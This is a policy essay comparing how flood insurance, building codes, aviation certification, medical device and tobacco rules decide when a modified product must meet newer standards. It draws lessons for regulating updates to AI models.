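An owner whose estimated costs come to 52 percent of the building's value has a reason to look for a cheaper estimate or a higher appraisal, and a local official may not want to tell a neighbor whose house has just flooded that it also has to be raised. To measure how often these pressures affect the result, one could check whether the percentages from thousands of decisions cluster at 48 or 49. But GAO found that FEMA generally did not collect or analyze the results of damage assessments, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

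After Hurricane Irma in 2017, local officials in Florida made about 20,000 damage assessments with FEMA's help or training. By December 2019 FEMA knew of about 2,200 substantially damaged properties, and 86 percent of them had come into compliance. However, that figure leaves out substantially damaged properties that nobody identified. Officials in one community told GAO that insurance payouts there had exceeded the community's own estimate of what the insured homes were worth, which suggests that the community had missed some substantially damaged homes. In Texas, FEMA could not say how many buildings Hurricane Harvey had substantially damaged almost two years after the storm.

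FEMA checks on communities mainly by visiting them and reviewing their permit files. Until 2019 its goal was to visit every high-risk community once every five years. Between 2008 and mid-2019 it met that goal for 13 percent of high-risk communities in Florida and 5 percent in Texas, and it never visited 31 percent of those in Texas. Flavelle and Schwartz (2020), in *Cities Widely Ignore Federal Flood Protection Rules, With Few Penalties*, reported FEMA data showing that as many as 250,000 insurance policies covered buildings that violated flood rules. Those buildings had produced more than $1 billion in claims over a decade. Not all of these violations were misjudged renovations, but they show how little pressure local governments were under.

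Hurricane Ian, which hit Lee County in September 2022, led to an unusually public fight over enforcement. In December 2023 FEMA asked the county for nearly 600 building permits and threatened to end its insurance discount if it did not send them, according to E&E News' *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty*. The following March, FEMA told the county and four of its municipalities that they would lose their discounts, worth about $370 a year on the average policy in the county. It cited unpermitted work, missing documents and poor monitoring of rebuilding, according to WGCU's *Lee County, FEMA at odds over compliance to Hurricane Ian rebuilding work* (2024).

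Lee County called the decision "punitive" and, in its defense, pointed to more than 5,800 citations and stop-work orders since the storm and more than 108,000 building permits. FEMA reconsidered after talks with the local governments revealed "miscommunications", according to the Miami Herald's *Southwest Florida may keep flood insurance discounts after all as FEMA reevaluates*. FEMA was tougher on the town of Fort Myers Beach, putting it on probation, adding a $50 charge to each policy and removing its 25 percent discount, the Miami Herald later reported.

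FEMA's complaint was largely about permits and paperwork, so the dispute doesn't show how many owners or officials had manipulated the 50 percent calculation. It does show why the penalties are hard to use, which local officials know. If one owner rebuilds without a permit, everyone in town with a flood policy pays more, including the people who followed the rules. The equivalent problem for AI would be a penalty, such as forcing a lab to withdraw a model that millions of people use, so drastic that a regulator would hesitate to impose it over a disputed calculation.

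### A code with several steps

Older American building codes often applied a similar cost test to ordinary renovations. The International Existing Building Code, a model code that many states and cities adopt, is more gradual. It sorts projects by type of work, and the owner's duties increase from one category to the next.

Imagine an old office building with 20,000 square feet of floor space.

1. A repair, such as fixing a broken stair rail, generally only has to restore what was there.
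2. A Level 1 alteration replaces materials or equipment with new ones that serve the same purpose, such as new ceilings or light fittings. The new parts must meet the code's requirements, and the rest of the building can mostly stay as it is.
3. A Level 2 alteration moves walls, adds or removes doors or windows, or extends systems such as wiring. The owner takes on further duties, especially on fire safety and exits, mainly in the area being rearranged.
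4. A Level 3 alteration rearranges more than 50 percent of the building's area, here more than 10,000 square feet. The owner has all the Level 2 duties plus some that reach beyond the work itself, such as enclosing the escape stairs down to the exit.

Changes of occupancy and additions have their own rules. Turning the offices into apartments is a change of occupancy, and the requirements depend on how the hazards of the new use compare with those of the old. If the new use is more hazardous, the exits may have to meet the standard for new buildings, even if the owner does little construction. An addition has to meet the code for new buildings, but the existing part doesn't have to be rebuilt to match, as long as the addition doesn't make it less safe or push the combined building over the height and area limits.

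The graded code still has a 50 percent line, but much less depends on it. An owner whose project grows from 49 to 51 percent of the floor area takes on some duties beyond those that already applied. In the flood program, the same two-point increase can mean having to raise the whole house instead of leaving the rest of it alone. Smaller projects also bring some improvement under the graded code, whereas an owner who stays at 47.5 percent under the flood rule can leave the old floor at its existing height, however many times the house has flooded.

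Floor area is also harder to dispute than market value, since anyone can measure it on the plans. But it can miss expensive work, since an owner could spend millions on new finishes and equipment without moving a wall and stay at Level 1. Having more categories also leads to more disputes about which one a project belongs in.

A graded rule works only if the required work can be divided. You can add sprinklers to one floor of an office building, but you can't usefully raise a third of a house. That is a decent reason for the flood program to have a single line for elevation, and the existing building code itself keeps the substantial improvement test for buildings in flood zones. A graded flood rule could still require smaller steps at 25 percent, such as moving the furnace and electrical panel above the expected flood level.

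Some duties for AI developers could be graded in the same way. A lab that fine-tunes an exempt model for legal work could retest the abilities most likely to have changed, and have to do a full evaluation only after a larger change. Protecting the weights from theft is more like raising a house, because a thief who gets the file gets the whole model. The change-of-occupancy rule is also useful. If a lab gives a chatbot control of customers' bank accounts, the weights might be identical, but the reasons for exempting the model may no longer apply.

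## How do aviation authorities decide which rules a modified aircraft must meet?

When a company changes an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out which parts of the plane the change affects. Those parts must meet the FAA's newest safety rules unless the company can justify using older ones, and the other parts stay under the rules that already applied to them. An airplane can therefore have a fuel system that meets a recent rule and landing gear that meets one from the 1960s.

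The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every plane built to that design. If the agency later tightens a rule, the design usually only has to meet the rules it was approved under, called its certification basis. Unlike the exemption in air pollution law, which belongs to a particular plant, this one belongs to the design, so a plane built this year can still be grandfathered.

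A manufacturer that changes its own design normally applies for an amended type certificate. Any other company can apply for a supplemental type certificate to modify that design, for example to convert an old passenger jet to carry freight. The FAA applies the same test to both kinds of application. The AI equivalent would be judging a downstream modifier's changes by the same standard as the original developer's.

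### When does a change need a new certificate?

Under *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), in the online federal code (eCFR), a company must apply for a new certificate if a change is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA's guidance for applicants, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), describes the test as whether most of the existing evidence that the plane meets the rules no longer applies. Moving the engines from the wings to the body would require a new certificate, as would changing an airplane from all-metal to all-composite.

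Few changes to existing designs have met this test. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), in which an industry committee reviewed past projects, includes two large changes that did not. One version of the Piper Cub, a small propeller plane, gained 188 percent in thrust under its existing certificate. Airbus lengthened the fuselage of its single-aisle jets and raised their weight and thrust by about 30 percent, also without a new certificate.

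### The changed product rule

Anything short of that comes under the changed product rule. The FAA adopted it because fewer products were completely new designs and more were repeated changes to old ones, as it explained in the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). Before then, a company could usually keep to the rules in the original certificate. The current text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, reverses that. The change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application, with four main exceptions:

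1. The change is not significant.
2. The change does not affect the area in question.
3. Meeting the newest rule would not contribute materially to safety.
4. Meeting the newest rule would be impractical, meaning that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety gained. The company cannot argue that it is too small or too poor to comply.

The company must justify an exception, and the FAA decides whether to grant it. Minor changes are exempt from this process, and airplanes weighing 6,000 pounds or less are treated more leniently.

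A change is automatically significant if it alters the plane's general configuration (roughly, its layout) or its principles of construction (its materials and building methods). It is also automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions the FAA relied on when it certified the plane, for example by letting it fly higher than anyone had tested. The FAA applies these criteria to the plane as a whole, so even a very unusual new component may not be significant.

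The agency worked with its counterparts in Europe, Canada and Brazil to classify common changes in advance. These are some of their examples for large airplanes.

| Change | Usual classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four wing-mounted engines to two | New certificate needed | Most of the old evidence no longer applies |
| Longer passenger cabin | Significant | New configuration; assumptions about evacuation and crash safety change |
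| Main structure from metal to composite | Significant | New principles of construction |
| Design weight up by more than 10 percent | Significant | Loads and flying qualities need checking again |
| Voice-activated cockpit controls | Probably significant | New way for pilots to operate the plane |
| Touchscreen cockpit controls | Usually not significant | Certification assumptions typically still hold |
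| New cabin interior, same length | Not significant | No change to the plane as a whole |
| Steel brakes to carbon brakes | Not significant | The company must recertify the brakes, but under the existing rules |

A list like this gives companies some of the certainty of a fixed number without relying on a single measure. But the authorities have to keep updating it, and it is least useful for new technology.

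### A winglet kit, step by step

Suppose a small company wants to sell new seats and winglets, the upturned wing tips that save fuel, for a jet it didn't build. To get a supplemental type certificate, it would go through eight steps.

1. The company identifies the exact version of the plane that it is changing, including any modifications already installed. It also lists earlier changes whose effects add to its own.
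2. It checks whether the project needs a new type certificate. The wings and engines stay where they are, so it doesn't.
3. It can choose to meet the newest rules for everything the project affects, and skip the argument over significance. This company wants to keep some older rules, so it continues.
4. It sorts the work into related groups. The winglets, stronger wing parts and some new fuel tank fasteners all depend on one another, so they form one group. The seats have a separate purpose and form another.
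5. It classifies each group. The winglets are significant if they require extensive work on the wing or a new flight manual, as they do here. The seats are not.
6. It lists the areas that the winglets affect, including parts that it won't touch. Winglets change the loads on the wing and the way the plane flies, and there are fuel tanks inside the wing. The cabin doors and brakes might stay under their old rules if the company can show that the winglets don't affect them.
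7. It asks for exceptions. The new fasteners have sealed caps that protect against lightning better than the old rule required, though not as well as the newest one requires. If the company shows that full compliance wouldn't materially improve safety, the FAA can accept the caps, which then become a mandatory part of the design.
8. The FAA checks that the resulting set of rules is adequate. It can impose a newer rule even when a change isn't significant. If a company puts an electronic flight display in an old plane whose rules don't cover lightning or strong radio signals, it has to meet the modern rules on both.

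Step 6 is the biggest difference from the 50 percent rule for flooded houses. A company that changes a plane's wings doesn't have to upgrade the whole plane, but it can't limit the review to the parts it replaced. The FAA made this narrower duty explicit in 2012 by replacing "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the new wording matched what the agency had intended and done all along.

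There is also an exception for secondary changes, which only restore something the main change disturbed. If a new cargo door weakens the frame around it, for example, the company may be able to reinforce the frame under the older rules, as long as the work adds no new capacity.

An owner can sometimes also undo an upgrade. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline installs a cabin that meets a newer crash standard for seats. A later owner, whose type of operation doesn't require those seats, can remove them and install a cabin certified to the plane's older rules. An AI developer would do the equivalent by discarding a model's latest version and starting again from an earlier, exempt one.

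### How far back does the FAA count?

If a plane has already gained 4 percent and 3 percent in weight without meeting newer rules, the FAA treats a proposed 5 percent increase as one of about 12 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold. *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), the FAA's instructions to its staff, says that one aim is to stop a design from evolving without meeting later safety standards.

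Aviation authorities count changes from the last time a company brought the affected area up to newer rules. Flood programs with cumulative counting drop old projects from the count after a set number of years. The aviation method makes more sense if the purpose is to detect how far a design has moved from what regulators checked. An AI regulator could likewise restart the count only when a developer puts the whole model through a current safety evaluation. This would also give developers a reason to do the evaluation.

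The FAA also tries to stop companies from splitting a project across several applications. A company that plans a sequence of changes should declare all of them in its first application, and the FAA can reopen an earlier decision if it finds that a new application belongs to such a sequence. According to the industry committee, the FAA has to judge two supplemental certificates as one change if they depend on each other.

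The starting point matters even more for the harder question of whether a plane needs a new certificate. The first 737, which the FAA certified in 1967, had a maximum takeoff weight of about 110,000 pounds. The 737 MAX 8, from 2017, has a maximum of about 182,000 pounds, which is 65 percent more than the original but less than 5 percent more than the 737-800 it was designed to replace. The committee reports that the FAA and companies have historically compared each design with the recent version. This lets a company change a design enormously in small steps without needing a new certificate.

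### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them farther forward and higher than on earlier 737s. This made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two nearly new planes. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

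The FAA had approved the MAX as an amendment to the 1967 certificate. It classified the MAX as a significant change, so the affected areas had to meet the newest rules unless Boeing won an exception. One exception was to a newer rule on cockpit alerts, meant to help pilots tell urgent warnings from less urgent ones and deal with them in order. The pilots in both crashes faced several alerts at once. Boeing had argued that full compliance would be impractical, reportedly putting the cost at more than $10 billion, and the FAA had agreed.

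The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, examined the 737 MAX's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product process, which worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect, how systems interacted or the demands on pilots. The panel recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also wanted criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs redesigning or a new certificate.

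This is a serious problem for any rule based on affected areas, because somebody has to know what the change affects before the review begins. The problem would probably be worse for AI models. An engineer can trace how a heavier wing tip loads the rest of the wing, but fine-tuning a model on one subject adjusts weights that the model also uses for other subjects. A developer might have to test widely to find out which abilities had changed.

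The MAX is weaker evidence that a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. MCAS was new, so the FAA could have examined it closely under its existing rules. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the 2019 panel found that the FAA had delegated too much of the work to Boeing, and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. A new certificate would have required a review of much more of the plane, but the FAA would still have been delegating that work to Boeing.

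### What did Congress change?

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 required the FAA to start revising the process for amended certificates within two years, define its key terms and evaluate changes from a whole-aircraft perspective. The agency also had to consider whether to set an age after which a certificate could no longer be amended.

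Another section barred the FAA from certifying a large airplane after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit alerting system distinguished among warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing was still waiting for approval of two more versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, which did not have such a system. It argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with the same alerts in all of them.

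In a spending law that took effect on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline, Congress exempted applications that companies had filed before the 2020 act. In exchange, the law required safety improvements across the MAX family, including another source of data on the plane's angle to the airflow and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Owners must retrofit existing MAX jets within three years of the FAA's approval of the MAX 10. The law exempted the planes that the deadline would have affected most, but its retrofit requirement also applies to hundreds of planes that the deadline would not have affected.

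### What have regulators done since?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes the agency's own extended review of the MAX and the conditions it set for the plane's return. Among other things, EASA let crews stop the controls from shaking during a false stall warning. EASA's rules on changed aircraft closely parallel the FAA's, and it belongs to the international group of regulators working on reform.

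In 2022 that group proposed a different starting point for deciding when a plane needs a new certificate. Regulators would compare it with a "reference type design", meaning the original design or a later one that had passed a complete review against current rules. The FAA set up its industry committee in April 2024 to advise on this and other proposals. The committee did not like the idea, but it designed a test in case the FAA adopted it. A large airplane would need a new certificate if it crossed at least three of these five lines:

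1. a different main layout or overall construction, such as a low wing instead of a high one
2. a large structural change, such as a fuselage more than 40 percent longer or a wing more than 30 percent larger
3. an accumulation of changes that extensively affects critical systems or the way the crew operates the plane
4. engines that work on a different principle
5. a change of more than 45 percent in thrust or maximum takeoff weight

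Compared with the first 737, the MAX 8 easily crosses the last line. Its wing is more than a third larger, which probably crosses the second. It has the same basic layout and still uses turbofans. The result would therefore depend on the third line, which has no numerical threshold.

To protect designs that the new test would catch, the committee also proposed a five-year transition period. After that, designs already near or over the threshold could grow by up to another 10 percent in features such as weight, thrust and wing area, and companies could have such a design declared a new reference. The committee argued that manufacturers, like power plant owners, had invested under the old interpretation. The proposal would thus extend grandfathering to the modification trigger itself, and the strictest test would apply mainly to future designs.

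The regulators' group objected in 2025 to several of the committee's definitions. It called one complex and imprecise, and warned that fewer changes could be classed as significant as a result. The committee simplified that definition in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), submitted in July. But the committee also proposed that a plane should need a new certificate only when a company has to re-establish "nearly all" of its compliance data. The threshold in the existing guidance is "most", so the proposal would make new certificates rarer.

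As of summer 2026, the reforms were still recommendations. The rule on when a plane needs a new certificate had not changed since 2000, and the FAA's 2016 guidance was still in force.

### Should manufacturers keep updating old designs?

Manufacturers have a decent case for derivatives, the new models they develop from existing ones. Airlines have flown the older design for millions of hours, which reveals problems that no test program would find. The FAA accepts this kind of evidence and sees little sense in changing a well-understood design just to satisfy a new standard. The industry committee adds that if every large improvement required a new certificate, companies would abandon some improvements that make planes safer. For instance, owners of small planes often install more powerful engines to climb better over obstacles.

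Derivatives also let pilots move between versions with little retraining. Airlines save money, and a pilot who flies two versions in a week has fewer differences to remember. But this can give the manufacturer a reason to play down the changes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by its Democratic majority staff, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

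The argument from experience is strongest for the parts of a plane that stay the same. Millions of flight hours on older 737s provided good evidence about the fuselage but none about MCAS, which those planes did not have.

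## When does a changed medical device need a new review?

The maker of a medical device in the United States usually decides for itself whether a change is significant, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that a change is not. The device maker writes down its reasons and keeps them on file in case a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspector asks to see them.

Until 1976, American law did not require anyone to show that a new device was safe or that it worked. The Medical Device Amendments changed that, but devices on the market before 28 May 1976 could stay on sale. Most later devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. Congress intended the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval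 instead, a stricter process that requires clinical data.

A pre-1976 device loses its grandfathered status if it changes too much. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. The same test applies to devices the FDA has cleared since 1976.

### What "could significantly affect" means

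Companies and the FDA have often disagreed about what "significantly" means. The agency published guidance in 1997 and tried to update it in 2011. According to *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017), a history of the dispute by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers claimed that the 2011 version would cause an exponential rise in submissions, and Congress had it withdrawn the next year.

The version now in force, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), turns the test into a set of flowcharts. Software has its own companion guidance. For other changes, a company works through roughly these steps:

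1. It asks whether it is making the change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
2. If not, it follows the charts for labeling, for technology and performance, and for materials. Some answers nearly always lead to a new 510(k), such as selling a prescription device over the counter or replacing mains power with a battery.
3. For most other changes, it assesses whether the change creates a new risk or significantly alters an existing one.
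4. If the assessment finds nothing, the company repeats the kind of testing it did on the original design. An unexpected result reopens the question.
5. If the tests go as expected, the company files its reasoning and can start selling the changed device.

One of the FDA's examples is a surgical laser for breaking up stones in the urinary tract. If the maker adds instructions that explain the existing settings more fully, it only has to keep its reasoning on file. If it adds instructions for destroying soft tissue, it needs a new 510(k), even though the laser is the same. Building codes treat a change of occupancy similarly.

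If the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the company has to submit a 510(k), even if the device then passes every routine test and even if the company has found a way to control the risk. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a lab whose update made a model much better at designing pathogens would need a review even if the lab had added filters to block such requests.

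The guidance also calls for companies to compare a changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, so that small changes add up. Suppose the FDA cleared a catheter 2.0 millimeters wide, and the company makes it 0.1 millimeters narrower each year. In the third year the company has to consider the whole 0.3-millimeter difference, not just that year's 0.1. If it submits the 1.7-millimeter version and the FDA clears it, it measures later changes from 1.7 millimeters.

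A company that wrongly decides against a submission risks a recall or prosecution, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)*. The FDA can inspect the company's file, but it doesn't approve the decision beforehand. This saves the agency from reviewing thousands of minor changes, but it leaves the first judgment to the company, which would have to pay for a review.

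### How small steps add up

A power plant that loses its exemption has to meet the standards for new plants, but a device that needs a new 510(k) only has to match another device, which the FDA may have cleared because it matched a third. The agency can therefore review a product line many times without anyone running a clinical study. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how a series of clearances, each for a slightly different device, can lead to a device that looks nothing like the original.

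For example, in 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. Ten years later it cleared software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders as substantially equivalent to the drug test. In 2008 the autoimmune software became the predicate for a test that identifies where in the body a tumor started. *Left to Their Own Devices*, an article on weaknesses in device review, attributes this sequence to the fact that all three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

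The best-known case of harm is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its metal ball moved against a metal socket. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

DePuy had matched the hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size to earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a professional society's account of the research. The chain of earlier devices went back to three hips from before 1976, which their makers had discontinued long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely to need another operation.

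By September 2008 Australia's joint replacement registry was reporting a high rate of repeat surgery among patients with the ASR XL. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and worldwide in 2010.

More than 500,000 Americans have received metal-on-metal hips of various makes, according to Rising and colleagues. Congress had always intended high-risk devices like these to go through premarket approval, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change. The FDA did not require approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, by which time the arrangement Congress had meant to be temporary had lasted 40 years. Manufacturers then had to stop selling the hips until the devices were approved, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal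 Hip Implants*.

The ASR XL combined features in a new way, so matching each feature to a different predicate couldn't establish how they would work together. The devices at the start of its predicate chain had also performed badly, so equivalence to them was poor evidence of safety. A voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a predicate, so other companies can keep citing a recalled device unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found against it.

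The hip is a single case, but *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) covers a whole category, the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The predicates that these meshes cited were about four and a half years old on average. But the typical mesh had 33 ancestors, and 97 percent of the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Of the 74 recent meshes with a published predicate, 12 descended from a mesh that its maker had recalled for a serious flaw in its design or materials. Zargar and Carr could not establish how many of the 12 had inherited the flaw. Their study is good evidence that old devices still support new clearances, but it doesn't measure the harm to patients.

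These chains now include AI devices. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that more than a third of the predicates for AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 did not use AI.

The same drift could happen under a rule that compared each frontier model only with the one before it. If the rule allowed each update to make a model up to 10 percent more useful to an attacker, ten updates could make it about 2.6 times as useful without any of them exceeding the limit.

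### Europe's test for older devices

The European Union replaced its medical device directives with a stricter regulation that applied from 26 May 2021. Devices that qualified under the directives can stay on sale without new certification until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their type, if they meet several conditions, including that the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. If the manufacturer makes such a change, it must get the device certified under the new regulation before selling it.

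The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) lists both significant and non-significant changes. It represents the views of national regulators but isn't legally binding.

| Type of change | Keeps transitional status | Ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Dropping a condition that the device treats | Adding a condition, or selling to laypeople as well as professionals |
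| Size | A stent length between two certified lengths | A stent length outside the certified range |
| Power | A different battery chemistry | Mains power instead of a battery |
| Operating system | A standard Windows update | A new version of Windows that requires changes to the device's own software |
| Algorithm | A change that doesn't alter diagnosis or treatment | A change to how the device works or is controlled that may alter diagnosis or treatment |
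| User's role | A new language or layout on the screen | Software takes over an input that the user had to supply |

The example changes in the middle column avoid a new review only if they don't worsen the balance of risks and benefits. Bug fixes and security updates normally don't need a new review either.

A rule like the one in the last row would also cover an AI model that started taking actions a person previously had to approve. Some of the rules on the list are stricter than the FAA's. For example, replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen ends a medical device's grandfathered status, but the FAA usually doesn't treat touchscreen cockpit controls as a significant change to the plane.

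Even with this long list, a manufacturer and a regulator could each find support in the guidance for opposing views of the same algorithm change. Its examples allow algorithm changes that don't affect diagnosis or treatment, but the question in its software flowchart is simply whether there is a "change of an algorithm".

As in the United States, the manufacturer first assesses the change itself and must be able to justify its conclusion. For most of these devices, a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices for the EU, also checks the changes. It can confirm in writing that a change is not significant, but it can't issue a new certificate under the old directives. So a manufacturer in the EU has to stay close to the design it certified under the directives, whereas one in the United States can get a changed device cleared and measure later changes from that version.

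### Approving changes in advance

Both tests work badly for software that its maker expects to keep improving. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review of an AI device in 2024 took 151 days. If a company retrained its software every three months, the next version would be ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last one.

Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, the company can make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for some systems.

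The FDA finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. The agency's 2024 draft guidance on plans for devices in general has the same structure. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds that the company has to set its test criteria in advance and specify which tests apply to each change.

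Under the draft, a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications", according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, and any change outside the plan has to go through the ordinary test. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists some changes as unsuitable for a plan, including fixes for safety problems, new patient populations and most changes that need new clinical data.

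Section 515C also limits drift. Another company that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, not with a version the maker later changed under the plan.

### A plan in use

The Fibresolve program analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 together with a change control plan. The first version used a neural network that analyzed only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which its maker, IMVARIA, developed under the plan. This version adds another network, with a different architecture, that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the program uses the original version.

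The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The plan had two kinds of limit:

1. The new version had to meet the minimum standards set for the original. It had to detect significantly more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear significantly more than 80 percent of those without it.
2. It could not be worse than the old version by as much as 10 percentage points on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

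The second version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the first. It correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement. The results come from a paper whose authors include company staff, and the FDA didn't have to review them before the second version was released.

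Using both limits is a good idea. If the plan only required each version to be nearly as good as the last, a program that lost 8 points of detection with every update could fall from 41 percent to 33 and then to 25, with each step looking acceptable on its own. The fixed minimum of 30 percent would stop the decline by the second update at the latest.

Under the European guidance, adding a network with a new architecture would probably count as a significant change. If Fibresolve had been on sale under the old directives, the update could have ended its transitional status, regardless of how well the updated version performed.

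Almarie and colleagues found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, or 17 percent, had plans. The final guidance came out that December, so later figures may well be higher.

Change control plans are probably the most useful part of device law for AI developers who update their models every day. A regulator could approve a class of routine updates along with a set of automated tests, and a developer could release any update that stayed within the limits. Fibresolve's maker could use 300 scans to measure how well it did its one job, but updates to a frontier model can have side effects. A frontier developer's plan would therefore have to set limits on all dangerous abilities, whatever the purpose of the update, and measure them against the version that the regulator reviewed.

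## What happens when any change, or any item on a list, ends the exemption?

Device makers and the FDA have argued for decades about which changes could "significantly" affect a device. When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it left out "significantly", so any physical change to a cigarette makes it a new product. In 2010, health insurance regulators listed the changes that end a plan's exemption and set a numerical limit on most of them. US tax law has a numerical limit for changes to loans.

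### Any change to a cigarette

The maker of a tobacco product that was on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 can keep selling it without review. The definition of a new product, in the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products*, covers everything that came later and "any modification" of a product's design, parts, ingredients, smoke or nicotine. The Clean Air Act also uses the word "any", but it counts a change only if emissions rise. The tobacco law has no second condition, so slightly reducing one flavoring makes a cigarette a new product, just as doubling its nicotine does.

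The maker of a new product has three ways to get it onto the market:

1. It can file a full application, showing that sales would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider both smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start.
2. It can file a report comparing the product with a predicate, meaning one that was on sale on the 2007 date or that the FDA has already found equivalent to such a product. The FDA clears the new product as "substantially equivalent" if it has the same characteristics, or if the differences don't raise different questions of public health.
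3. It can ask for an exemption if it is making only a minor change to an additive.

Almost all manufacturers filed equivalence reports, an idea Congress had borrowed from device law. The word "any" had removed the judgment about whether a change matters, and the reports brought it back. But the FDA makes that judgment, because a cigarette maker, unlike a device maker, has to send its changes to the agency.

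### The backlog

Congress let companies keep selling products they had introduced between February 2007 and 22 March 2011 if they filed a report by the end of that period, unless the FDA ruled against them. Companies that filed later had to wait for clearance before selling. The FDA received nearly 3,600 reports by the deadline, almost all of them in the last few days (FDA, 2018).

GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013) found that two years later, the FDA had made final decisions on 6 of the 3,788 equivalence reports it had received by January 2013. For most reports, the initial checks, such as whether any information was missing, had taken more than a year and a half. The agency had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in industry fees, so money was not the problem. Officials blamed incomplete reports and the time it took to hire and train staff for a center that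 had opened in 2009.

Manufacturers replied that the FDA had told them too late what a report should contain. FDA Law Blog's *When is a very very long delay the same thing* (2013) agreed and argued that a long enough delay amounts to a ban. That was a fair complaint for companies waiting to launch a product. But the delay had the opposite effect on the thousands of products already on sale, which companies could keep selling until the FDA reached a decision.

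In April 2018, seven years after the deadline, the FDA stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the early reports because it thought those products were less likely to raise new health questions. In many cases, the only change was a switch to cigarette paper that met fire safety standards. The products can stay on sale, but companies can't use them as predicates, which limits the kind of drift that occurred with artificial hips. By April 2018, the agency had resolved a little over 1,000 of the early reports: companies had withdrawn 847, and the FDA had cleared 107 products and ordered 84 off the market.

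The agency did much better with products that were not yet on sale, resolving 93 percent of more than 2,500 reports by March 2018. It cleared 601 products and rejected 202. Companies withdrew nearly 900 others, in many cases probably because they expected a rejection. So the strict rule kept some products off the market, and the worst of the backlog came from the rush at the start. The FDA later also fell behind on full applications, and HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, recommended a plan to clear them and meet the 180-day legal deadline.

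### Is the label part of the cigarette?

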